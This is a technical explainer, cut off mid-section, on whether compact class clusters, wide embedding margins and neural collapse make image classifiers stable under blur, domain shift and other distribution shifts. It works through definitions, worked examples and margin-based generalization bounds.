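# Do compact class clusters and wide margins in an embedding make classifiers stable under distribution shift?

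## Embeddings, margins, clusters and kinds of shift

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Engineers train it on labelled photographs, freeze its weights and put it to use, usually on pictures that differ somewhat from the training photographs. Any such difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift. Blur is a simple example. A network trained on clear photographs starts receiving blurred ones because the camera's lens has drifted out of focus. The objects are the same, and a person can usually still name them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured the effect of blur on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. It mislabelled 23.9% of clear test photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand object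 classes. With defocus blur added, the error rate was about 61.5%, averaged over five strengths of blur. ResNet-50 is an old network, so these figures illustrate the kind of damage blur can do rather than the current state of the art.

The network still classified well over a third of the blurred photographs correctly. A popular explanation is geometric. The network maps each photograph to a point in a high-dimensional space, where boundaries separate the classes. If the points of each class sit close together and the classes lie far apart, a photograph's point should be able to move a long way before it crosses a boundary. Testing this requires exact definitions of "close together", "far apart" and "a long way", and researchers use several of each.

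### Encoder and head

Nearly every modern classifier has two parts, an encoder and a classifier head. The encoder, which contains almost all of the layers, turns an input x into a list of numbers z, called the embedding of x. The head turns the embedding into one score per class. It is usually linear, which means the score of class k is w_k·z + b_k, where w_k is a weight vector and b_k is a number called the bias. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

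Because the scores are linear, the points where two classes score equally form a flat surface (a straight line in two dimensions). The decision boundaries are pieces of these surfaces, and freezing the network fixes the boundaries in place. Blur can therefore change a prediction only by causing the encoder to map the photograph to a point on the other side of a boundary.

### Three meanings of "margin"

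The embedding margin is the distance from an embedding to the nearest decision boundary. For an input whose true class is y, and with j running over the rival classes, it is

m = min over j ≠ y of [ (w_y − w_j)·z + (b_y − b_j) ] / ‖w_y − w_j‖

The numerator is the true class's score minus rival j's score. The denominator is the length of the difference between their weight vectors, which is the rate at which the true class's lead shrinks as the embedding moves straight towards the boundary between the two classes. Dividing the lead by this rate gives the distance to that boundary, and the minimum selects the rival whose boundary is nearest. If m is positive, the prediction is correct, and no movement of the embedding shorter than m can change it. If m is negative, some rival outscores the true class.

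Many papers report the raw score gap, the difference between the two highest scores, as the margin. It is easier to compute because it isn't divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) shows that this gap is proportional to the distance in embedding space when all the weight vectors are equally far apart. Otherwise it can be misleading. Suppose rival A trails the true class by 1 point and the weight difference has length 1, while rival B trails by 2 points and the weight difference has length 4. A is the runner-up, but its boundary is at a distance of 1, while B's is at 0.5.

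The input margin is the smallest change to a picture, measured in pixel values, that alters the predicted class. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, call margins in output space and input space "very different" despite the similar names, and note that nobody can compute the input margin exactly for a deep network. Researchers estimate it with an attack, an algorithm that searches for a small change that flips the prediction. The size of any change it finds is an upper bound on the margin. The input margin is a worst-case quantity. Blur alters many pixels but is not chosen to cross the decision boundary, so a photograph can keep its predicted class under a blur much larger than its input margin.

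In networks trained specifically to resist attacks, the raw score gap often increases with the estimated input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues found rank correlations of up to 0.86 between the two, with two CIFAR-10 networks as exceptions. They doubt that input margins mean much in networks without this training, where every picture lies close to a boundary in pixel space. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) criticizes the literature for using "margin" to refer to output, input and hidden-layer quantities alike, so readers of any claim that larger margins help need to check which margin was measured.

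### Compactness and separation

In a small example of how the measures work, two photographs of cats have the embeddings (4, 3) and (3, 4), and two of dogs have (4, −3) and (3, −4). The head has the weight vectors (0, 1) for cat and (0, −1) for dog, and both biases are zero, so the boundary is the horizontal axis. The cat at (4, 3) scores 3 as a cat and −3 as a dog, a raw score gap of 6. Dividing this by 2, the length of the weight difference, gives an embedding margin of 3. The other cat has a margin of 4, and the two dogs also have margins of 3 and 4.

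Within-class scatter measures compactness as the sum of the squared distances from the embeddings to their own class mean. The cats' mean is (3.5, 3.5), and each of the four embeddings lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from its class mean, so the within-class scatter is 2. Between-class scatter measures absolute separation as the sum of the squared distances from the class means to the overall mean, counted once for every member of the class. Here it is 4 × 12.25 = 49. The Fisher ratio measures separation relative to spread by dividing between-class scatter by within-class scatter, which gives 24.5. Some definitions use a single direction or correct for the number of classes, so Fisher ratios from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

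The silhouette score of an embedding compares a, its mean distance to the other members of its class, with b, its mean distance to the members of the nearest other class. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1. For the cat at (4, 3), a is about 1.41 and b is about 6.54, so the score is 0.78. The average over all four photographs is 0.80.

One more index will recur, the class separation R² that Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, used. It rests on cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

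R² = 1 − (mean cosine distance within classes / mean cosine distance overall)

In the example, the mean distance within classes is 0.02 and the overall mean distance is 0.51 (both averages include each embedding's zero distance to itself), so R² is 0.96. An R² of 1 means that all embeddings of a class point in the same direction. Kornblith and colleagues measured lower values for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, between 0.349 and 0.845 depending on the loss function (the quantity that training minimises). These networks' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

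None of these cluster measures depends on the head. Raising the bias for dog by 5 moves the boundary up to a height of 2.5 and reduces the margin of the cat at (4, 3) from 3 to 0.5. Both scatters, the Fisher ratio, the silhouette score and R² stay the same. Compact classes that are far apart leave room for wide margins, but the head still has to put the boundary in the middle of the gap.

### The scale problem

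With the bias restored, multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves all scores, and hence all predictions, unchanged.

| Quantity | Original network | Embeddings × 10, head weights ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score gap of the cat at (4, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Its embedding margin | 3 | 30 |
| Within-class scatter | 2 | 200 |
| Between-class scatter | 49 | 4,900 |
| Fisher ratio | 24.5 | 24.5 |
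| Mean silhouette score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| R² | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Embedding margin ÷ √(total variance) | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The margin has grown tenfold, but the classifier is no better. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, point out that the same rescaling works between successive layers of any ReLU network, a network whose units pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Their remedy, shown in the last row, is to divide the margin by the square root of the embedding's total variance, which is the sum of each coordinate's variance over the training set. In the example, the total variance is 12.75, its square root is about 3.57, and the normalised margin is 0.84 whatever the scale.

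Normalising makes margins from two networks roughly comparable, but for a distribution shift it is more informative to compare each margin with the displacement, the distance that the shift moves an embedding. Suppose blur moves the cat from (4, 3) to (4, 1). The displacement of 2 is smaller than the margin of 3, so the prediction holds. In the rescaled network, the same blur moves the cat from (40, 30) to (40, 10), a displacement of 20 against a margin of 30. The ratio of displacement to margin is two thirds in both networks. A training method that doubled every margin and every displacement would therefore make the classifier no more stable under blur.

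The direction of a move also matters. A move from (4, 3) to (9, 3) has length 5, more than the margin, but it runs parallel to the boundary and leaves the prediction unchanged. A move from (4, 3) to (4, −1) has length 4 and changes the prediction from cat to dog. The embedding margin thus guarantees that any shorter displacement leaves the prediction unchanged, while the effect of a longer one depends on where it ends.

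### Kinds of shift

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) describes several changes that cause image classifiers to make errors, including blur, colour jitter, a fish on a grass field that the network mistakes for a rabbit, and even new photographs collected in the same way as the training set. These changes affect the embeddings differently, so a result about one need not hold for another.

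Corruptions degrade an existing image. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five strengths each. They also made CIFAR-10-C from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. Every corrupted image has a clean original, so researchers can run both through the encoder and measure directly how far the embedding moves.

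Displacement is harder to define for a change of domain or style. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, a dataset of 9,991 images of the same seven classes in four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). Researchers train on some domains and test on one they held out. A sketch of a giraffe in such a test is not the shifted version of a particular photograph, so the displacement of an individual image has no clear meaning. One can only compare where the sketched giraffes lie as a group with where the photographed ones do.

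The mix of subgroups can also change. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, uses the term subpopulation shift when training and test data contain the same domains in different proportions. When they have no domain in common, as in PACS, the term is domain generalization. If only the proportions change, each image's embedding stays the same. Accuracy drops because a subgroup that was rare in training, and whose members may have small or negative margins, has become common. The usual score in *WILDS* is accuracy on the worst domain, since an average can hide low accuracy on a rare subgroup.

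All of these are same-class shifts, in which the classes stay the same and only the look or mix of the inputs changes. In new-class transfer, engineers keep the encoder but replace the head with one trained on classes the encoder never learned. Kornblith and colleagues did this when they reused ImageNet encoders to classify kinds of food, cars and flowers. Removing the old head also removes its boundaries and margins, so the new classifier's performance depends on whether the embedding still carries the details that distinguish the new classes.

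Same-class shift and transfer can overlap. Hendrycks and Dietterich retrained only the last layer of several ImageNet networks to recognise 25 broad types such as "bird", then tested them on subtypes missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar bird species. Accuracy was noticeably lower on those subtypes. This is a same-class shift because the label "bird" had not changed, but it somewhat resembles transfer because the subtypes were new.

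The phrase "out-of-distribution generalization" has two meanings in the literature. Kornblith and colleagues use it for the same classes under some degree of shift and treat transfer separately. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) uses it for classes that do not overlap with the training classes, tests it by training a new classifier on the frozen embeddings, and acknowledges that earlier work defined the problem differently. The same paper reports that weakening neural collapse in the encoder (the late-training state in which each class's embeddings shrink towards a single point) improves out-of-distribution generalization. Because that experiment used new classes and a new classifier, it does not show that compact classes make a frozen classifier fragile when images of its training classes are blurred.

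## How training makes class clusters compact and far apart

Most image classifiers learn by minimising a loss called cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the class scores f_1, …, f_C into probabilities, p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j), and the loss on an image of class y is −log p_y. Minimising this loss for long enough tends to widen margins and tighten clusters, even without an added term that rewards either.

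### Gradient descent and the maximum margin

Suppose the embeddings are frozen, some linear head can separate the classes perfectly, and gradient descent trains only the head. No finite weights minimise the loss, because doubling the weights of a head that makes no mistakes always lowers it further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction matters for the predictions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. For two classes with labels y_n = ±1, the weight vector after t steps is

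w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t), where ŵ minimises ‖w‖² subject to y_n (w·z_n) ≥ 1 for every n

The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the first term eventually dominates. The same paper proves a version of this result for cross-entropy with many classes.

This happens because, once an image is safely classified, its pull on the weights is roughly proportional to exp(−gap), where the gap is its raw score gap. The two cats in the earlier example are at distances 3 and 4 from the boundary. If the weights have grown until every gap is five times the distance, the gaps are 15 and 20, so the nearer cat pulls e⁵ ≈ 148 times as hard as the other. As the weights grow, the boundary's position comes to depend almost entirely on the images closest to it. If someone had raised the boundary to a height of 2.5, as in that example, further training of the head would bring it back to the horizontal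 axis, midway between the nearest cat and the nearest dog.

This happens slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the margin approaches its maximum only at the rate 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the error rate on validation images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 over the same period because growing weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes.

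The theorem applies to plain gradient descent with a small enough learning rate. Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, ended up at a different boundary in the paper's two-dimensional test. The theorem also assumes fixed embeddings, which is a more serious limit here because it leaves unexplained where the encoder puts the points that the head then separates.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks in which all layers train. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its scores by c^L. A ReLU network without biases has this property, with L equal to the number of layers, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies the scores by eight. To remove this scaling effect, Lyu and Li divide the smallest raw score gap in the training set by ‖θ‖^L,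 where θ contains all the weights. For losses with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, they prove that a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training image is correctly classified.

The conclusion is weaker than for a linear head. The direction of the weights approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but in a deep network that point may not be the maximum. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It does not cover networks with biases, although the normalised margin of a network with biases also grew in Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their margin differs from the embedding margin because it divides by the weights of every layer, not just the head, so an increase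 in one does not imply an increase in the other.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the embeddings themselves. They trained 480 networks of three types (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, and kept going for hundreds of epochs, well past the point where training errors had all but disappeared. In this late phase they observed four trends, which together make up neural collapse:

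- **NC1, variability collapse.** The embeddings of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- **NC2, simplex arrangement.** Measured from the global mean, the class means approach equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, and these angles are as large as possible.
- **NC3, self-duality.** The head's weight vectors line up with the class means, up to a common scale.
- **NC4, nearest-mean classification.** The head's prediction comes to agree with a simple rule that picks the class whose training mean is closest.

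A short calculation gives the angles in NC2. Let u_1, …, u_C be the class means after subtracting the global mean and scaling to length 1. Because the original lengths were equal, these vectors add up to zero. If every pair has cosine c, then

0 = ‖u_1 + … + u_C‖² = C + C(C − 1)c, so c = −1/(C − 1)

For four classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/3, an angle of about 109.5 degrees, and the means sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The first mean can be written as u_1 = (0.866, −0.289, −0.289, −0.289), and u_2, u_3 and u_4 have the large entry in the second, third and fourth positions. The product of u_1 and u_2 is then 2 × 0.866 × (−0.289) + 2 × 0.289² ≈ −0.33. No four unit vectors can have pairwise cosines that are all lower, because the squared length of their sum would be negative. With a thousand classes the cosine is about −0.001, so the best possible separation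 is barely more than 90 degrees.

These facts determine the embedding margins under complete collapse. The boundary between two classes crosses the midpoint of the line between their means, so each training image's margin is half the distance between means. With four classes, the means are √(2 + 2/3) ≈ 1.63 apart, in units of their distance from the global mean, and the margin is 0.82. With a thousand classes, the margin is 0.71.

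To measure NC1, Papyan and colleagues compute

tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the embeddings around their own class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the global mean, † marks the pseudoinverse (an inverse restricted to the directions in which Σ_B is not zero), and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the cat and dog example, Σ_W has 0.25 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. The class means differ only in height, so Σ_B has a single non-zero entry, 12.25. The index is (0.25 / 12.25) / 2 ≈ 0.01. The horizontal spread of the cats and dogs doesn't affect the index, because the class means don't differ in that direction.

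How far classes collapse depends heavily on the dataset. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that within-class variation fell to about one ten-thousandth of between-class variation on MNIST but exceeded it on ImageNet, where the networks were trained on only 600 images per class. Papyan and colleagues also trained without augmentation, the common practice of adding randomly altered copies of the training images. Augmentation hinders collapse further by adding variation within each class. A large classifier trained in the usual way is therefore better understood as moving toward neural collapse than as reaching it.

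Papyan and colleagues credit collapse with better generalisation and robustness, but their accuracy figures only partly support this. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last, test accuracy rose in 18 of 21 dataset-network combinations, with a median change of about 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, two of them on ImageNet, where DenseNet dropped from 65.04% to 62.38%. By the end of training, attacks also needed to change test images more to succeed. But the gains only coincided with collapse, and much else about the networks changed in the same epochs.

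### Why collapse is optimal for deep networks

The unconstrained features model assumes that training can place each embedding anywhere on a sphere, without having to compute it from an image. The loss on a cat image is lowest where the cat score exceeds the other class scores by the most. That point is the same for all cat images, so their embeddings all end up there. If each class has the same number of images, the symmetric arrangement of the class means then gives the lowest total loss. Critics object that a real encoder must compute its embeddings from images.

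*Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the simplification introduces little error for very deep ResNets and transformers. Both are stacks of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. When training minimises the loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights, every global optimum is approximately collapsed, and the distance from full collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L, where L is now the number of blocks.

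The proof relies on the fact that a deep stack of blocks can move points while the sum of its squared weights stays close to zero. For example, L blocks can multiply a number by approximately e^a if each has weight a/L, since (1 + a/L)^L approaches e^a as L grows. The sum of the squared weights is L × (a/L)² = a²/L, which goes to zero. The proof extends this to the whole training set by using separate groups of blocks to move separate training images to their ideal positions.

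It rests on several assumptions:

- All classes have the same number of training examples.
- A normalisation step (LayerNorm) between blocks keeps every internal vector at a fixed length.
- Each block contains one linear layer, apart from any attention layers, and the weight penalty has constant strength.
- No training image occurs twice. For transformers, identical inputs must carry identical labels, which rules out ordinary language-model pretraining, where the same text can continue in many ways.

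If blocks contain two linear layers, the result has been proved only when the penalty on all layers but the last weakens with depth. With a constant penalty the question is open, though such networks do not reach collapse on one constructed dataset. The theorem is about global optima and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds one. In experiments with 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, however, gradient descent produced stronger collapse in deeper networks.

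For image classifiers, none of these assumptions requires correct labels. A network deep enough to map each training image to its assigned corner can do so even when the labels are random. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites experiments in which such collapse occurs with random labels, and concludes that the presence of collapse cannot indicate whether a network generalises.

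### Losses that press harder

Ordinary training often stops well short of collapse, so researchers have designed losses that directly promote compactness or separation. Many of these losses come from face recognition, where each person is a class.

Centre loss keeps a centre c_k for every class and adds a penalty to cross-entropy:

L = −log p_y + (λ/2) ‖z − c_y‖²

Centre loss adds a term that pulls each embedding towards the centre of its class with a force proportional to the distance, and λ sets the strength of the pull. This term doesn't push the centres apart, and it would be zero if every image had the same embedding, so cross-entropy has to separate the classes. The term also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Shrinking all embeddings and centres tenfold cuts it to a hundredth, even if the head is rescaled to keep the logits the same.

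Losses based on angles avoid this. A cosine softmax scales every embedding and every weight vector to length 1, so the score of class k is s·cos θ_k, where θ_k is the angle between the embedding and the class's weight vector, and s is the inverse of a temperature τ. Consider four classes and an embedding with cosine 0.8 to its own class and 0.3 to each other class. The loss pulls the embedding towards its own class vector with a strength of s(1 − p_y), which is 0.65 at s = 1, 0.20 at s = 10, and about 0.00003 at s = 30. At a low temperature (large s), the pull therefore becomes very weak once the classes are distinguishable, even if the cluster is still fairly loose. At a high temperature the pull never stops, because even a perfectly collapsed four-class network gives the true class a probability of only 0.56 at s = 1.

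CosFace and ArcFace, two losses from 2018, handicap the true class during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, subtract a margin m from its cosine, while Deng (2018), in *ArcFace*, adds the margin to its angle. Both fit the formula

L = −log [ exp(s·g) / (exp(s·g) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s·cos θ_j)) ]

with different choices of g, which *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) spells out for CosFace and *On Training Targets and Activation Functions for Deep Representation Learning* (2022) for ArcFace. For the same embedding as before, with s = 10 and illustrative margins, the effect is as follows.

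| Loss | g | Value of g | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine softmax | cos θ_y | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | cos θ_y − m | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 radians | cos(θ_y + m) | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The plain cosine softmax loss is already close to zero for this embedding. The other two losses are still substantial, and they shrink only if the embedding turns further towards its own class vector or the rival vectors turn away. Training with them therefore makes the classes tighter and the gaps between them wider, both measured in angle.

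Supervised contrastive loss does without class vectors and compares images with one another. For an image a in a training batch, let P(a) be the other images of its class and A(a) all the other images. With all vectors z scaled to length 1, *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives the loss as

L_a = −(1/|P(a)|) Σ_{p∈P(a)} log [ exp(z_a·z_p/τ) / Σ_{j∈A(a)} exp(z_a·z_j/τ) ]

The numerator rewards similarity to images of the same class. *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning* (2025) shows that averaging this reward over P(a) amounts to pulling a towards the mean of those images. It also warns that the mean is a poor target when many labels are wrong. The denominator pushes a away from the rest of the batch. The original paper, *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), found that averaging outside the logarithm, as this formula does, performs significantly better than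 averaging inside it.

Temperature again determines how long the loss keeps pushing classes apart and which images it pushes on most. When the embeddings are scaled to length 1, the cat at (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.96 to the other cat and of 0.28 and 0 to the two dogs. At τ = 1, its loss is 0.64, and the nearer dog accounts for 57% of the push from the dogs. At τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.001, and the nearer dog accounts for 94%. A low temperature concentrates the push on the most easily confused images of other classes, and the push weakens once those images are far enough away.

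### From training images to test images

Every result so far concerns training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether new images from the same source also collapse. They define two forms of test collapse, both for training that continues indefinitely on a fixed training set. In weak test collapse, the network maps every new image to one of the C points, possibly the wrong one. Strong test collapse also requires that point to be the one for the image's most probable class.

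Strong test collapse is unrealistic because the definition requires it for training sets of any size. A network trained on ten images would have to classify all future images as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, but the encoder would have to map a continuous range of images, including ones it wasn't trained on, to a few exact points. Even then, the network could be inaccurate because it could map images to the wrong points.

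In their experiments, Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, until the training loss was close to zero. They then divided within-class variance by between-class variance, once for the training images and once for the test images, each time using the class means of the set in question. The ratio for test images never became negligible, and it stayed far above the ratio for training images. (Even the training ratio levelled off above zero in some cases, for instance with VGG on CIFAR-10.)

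The two ratios can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased a ResNet-18's training set from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the test embeddings became more compact and the training embeddings became less compact. The change in the training embeddings partly reflects when they stopped training, since they expect training variance to vanish eventually for a set of any size. Still, at the point where an engineer would measure compactness, the network with tighter training clusters had looser test clusters and generalised worse. Hui and colleagues also caution against reading much into the link between compact test clusters and test accuracy, since widely scattered test embeddings lead to noisy decisions almost by definition.

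Later theory is more favourable, but under stronger conditions. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the gap between the within-class variance of the training images and that of the whole population is at most of order 1/√n_c, where n_c is the number of training images in the class, so four times as many images halve the bound. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which kept the training set fixed and continued training. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) shows that when the classes are already well separated in the input data, training produces both approximate collapse and a small test error. Because the separation of the data accounts for both, the result gives no reason to think that forcing collapse on less separated classes would reduce the error.

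Both results assume that new images come from the same distribution as the training images, so neither covers blur or a change of domain. Training and test geometry can differ greatly even without such a shift. Papyan and colleagues' DenseNet classified at least 99.6% of its ImageNet training images correctly, so nearly all of them had positive embedding margins. Its final test accuracy was 62.38%, so more than a third of the test images lay on the wrong side of a boundary. Margins and compactness computed on the training set do not reflect these errors. Measuring how much displacement a classifier can tolerate in use therefore requires margins from images it did not train on.

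## The case from margin theory

Margin theory first addressed how well classifiers generalize from training data to new data from the same distribution. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, trace large-margin linear classifiers to Vladimir Vapnik's work of 1982 and the first rigorous bounds for them to 1998. An early success was explaining boosting, which repeatedly adds simple classifiers to a weighted vote. The vote grows more complex with each addition, yet the gap between its training error and its error on new data often stays stable. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) restates the first margin bound for such votes, in which the penalty for complexity shrinks as the margin grows and does not depend on the number of classifiers.

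### A bound for a linear head

The simplest case has two classes, a fixed encoder, and a linear head whose weight vector has length 1 and whose boundary passes through the origin. Let n be the number of training images, r the greatest length of any embedding, and ρ a margin threshold chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training images,

error on new images ≤ (share of training images with margin below ρ) + 2r/(ρ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

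Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) prove the general form, and notes from MIT work out the linear case. The first term of the bound counts training images that are misclassified or that are classified correctly by a margin of less than ρ. The second accounts for fitting the head to this particular sample, and the third for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative.

With 50,000 training images, embeddings of length at most 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound at ρ = 0.1 is 3% + 8.9% + 0.7% = 12.6% if 3% of training margins are below 0.1. If 6% are below 0.2, the bound at ρ = 0.2 is 6% + 4.5% + 0.7% = 11.2%. Doubling the threshold halves the second term but counts more images in the first, so the bound is lowest for classifiers that keep nearly all their training images far from the boundary. The bound doesn't depend on the number of embedding dimensions, which is much of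 its appeal for networks whose embeddings have thousands of them.

The second term comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Each training image gets a random label of +1 or −1, and the complexity is the best correlation any function in the class achieves with those labels, averaged over many random labelings. For the linear heads here, it is at most r/√n. The proof then replaces the error count with a margin loss, which is 1 for a misclassified image and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ. The slope of this loss is at most 1/ρ, as also noted in other IISc notes on the margin loss. When ρ is large, small changes in the scores barely change the loss, and the head has less scope to lower it by fitting chance patterns in the sample.

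*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) describes a sharper result that Grønlund and colleagues proved in 2020. If every training margin exceeds γ, the main term becomes a constant times ln n/(γ²n). With n = 50,000 images, that fraction is about 0.022 at γ = 0.1 and 0.005 at γ = 0.2, so doubling the margin cuts it to a quarter. A matching lower bound shows that the result can't be improved much.

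These results assume that the encoder was fixed before anyone looked at the training images, but it is usually trained on those same images. A deep encoder can collapse even randomly labelled images into compact class clusters, so a network can have wide training margins and still classify new images at chance accuracy. A valid bound for the whole network must also account for the encoder's flexibility.

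### A bound for the whole network

Bartlett and colleagues do this with the spectral complexity R, computed from the weights of all L layers. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every γ > 0 and every network of a given layout,

error on new images ≤ R̂_γ + Õ( ‖X‖₂ R ln W / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

For a ReLU network,

R = (s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_L) × ( Σ_i (b_i/s_i)^{2/3} )^{3/2}

The terms have the following meanings.

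- γ is a threshold on the raw score gap, and R̂_γ is at most the share of training images whose gap is γ or less.
- ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. If all have length r, then ‖X‖₂/n equals r/√n, as in the linear bound.
- s_i is the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The product of these norms limits how far the scores can move when the input moves by one unit. Three layers that each stretch by at most 2 can amplify a change in the input at most eightfold.
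- b_i adds up the lengths of the weight vectors of the units in layer i, after subtracting a reference matrix. The reference can be zero for a plain network and the identity for a ResNet, whose blocks start out close to passing their input through.
- W is the largest width of any layer, counting the input. Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

Doubling the last-layer weights of a plain network doubles both R and every raw score gap, so the ratio R/γ does not change. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that a bound needs this normalisation because, without R, scaling up the weights alone would lower the bound.

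Bartlett and colleagues use the bound mainly to normalise margins, dividing each training image's gap by R‖X‖₂/n, rather than to estimate a given network's error. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and again with random ones. The raw gaps had similar distributions, but after normalisation the gaps of the network with random labels were much smaller. Normalised margins were far larger on MNIST, where many methods reach about 1% error, than on CIFAR-10. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing while the excess of test error over training error levelled off, and dividing by the margins removed the growth. The normalised margin is therefore related to how difficult the data are to fit.

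Both bounds apply to new data from the same distribution as the training data, so they do not cover blurred photographs or sketches unless the training set was a random sample of those too. In the cat and dog example, suppose a shift lowers the second coordinate of every cat's embedding by 5. The cats move from (4, 3) and (3, 4) to (4, −2) and (3, −1), and the classifier now labels both as dogs. The bounds stay the same, because they are computed from the unshifted training images and the weights.

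### How well margins predict the generalization gap

A bound can be far from the actual error and still rank networks correctly. Jiang and colleagues tested this by predicting the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, from training margins alone. They approximated the margin at a given layer by dividing the raw score gap by its rate of change with respect to that layer's output. They normalised the margins, discarded the misclassified training images and summarised each layer's distribution with five numbers (the median, the two quartiles, and two "fences" that mark the outer range). They did this for four layers, including the input, and predicted the gap with a linear regression on the logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers per network.

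The networks were 216 nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and 324 ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They differed in width, regularisation, data augmentation or learning rate, and some of the convolutional networks learned from a training set with 20% wrong labels. The table gives the share of variation in the gap that the regression explained. Every row except the second uses the adjusted R², which corrects for the number of predictors. (This R² measures the fit of a regression and has nothing to do with the class separation R² defined earlier.)

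| Margins used | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| The same, predicting held-out networks | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Spectrally normalised gap at the output | 0.73 | – | – |

This is strong evidence that margins carry information about generalisation, and the held-out row largely rules out overfitting of the regression. It gives less support to the embedding margin in particular, because even the best single layer explained less than half of the variation for the CIFAR-10 ResNets. Margins can also change in different directions at different layers. In one comparison of convolutional networks, hidden-layer margins widened as test accuracy rose from 55.2% to 85.1%, while input margins shrank slightly.

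A network with a small gap between training and test accuracy can still perform poorly on both sets of images. Jiang and colleagues obtained some of their small-gap networks by regularising them so heavily that training accuracy fell. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) instead compares the test errors of 100 convolutional networks, which differed because the networks' initial weights differed in scale. The area under the curve of sorted, normalised margins was a good guide to the networks' relative test performance. All these test sets came from the same source as the training images.

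### Training for wider margins

If wide margins only accompanied good generalisation, training for them would not help. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) derives a training method, MR², from a margin bound for a linear head on top of a given encoder. For K classes of equal size and N training images,

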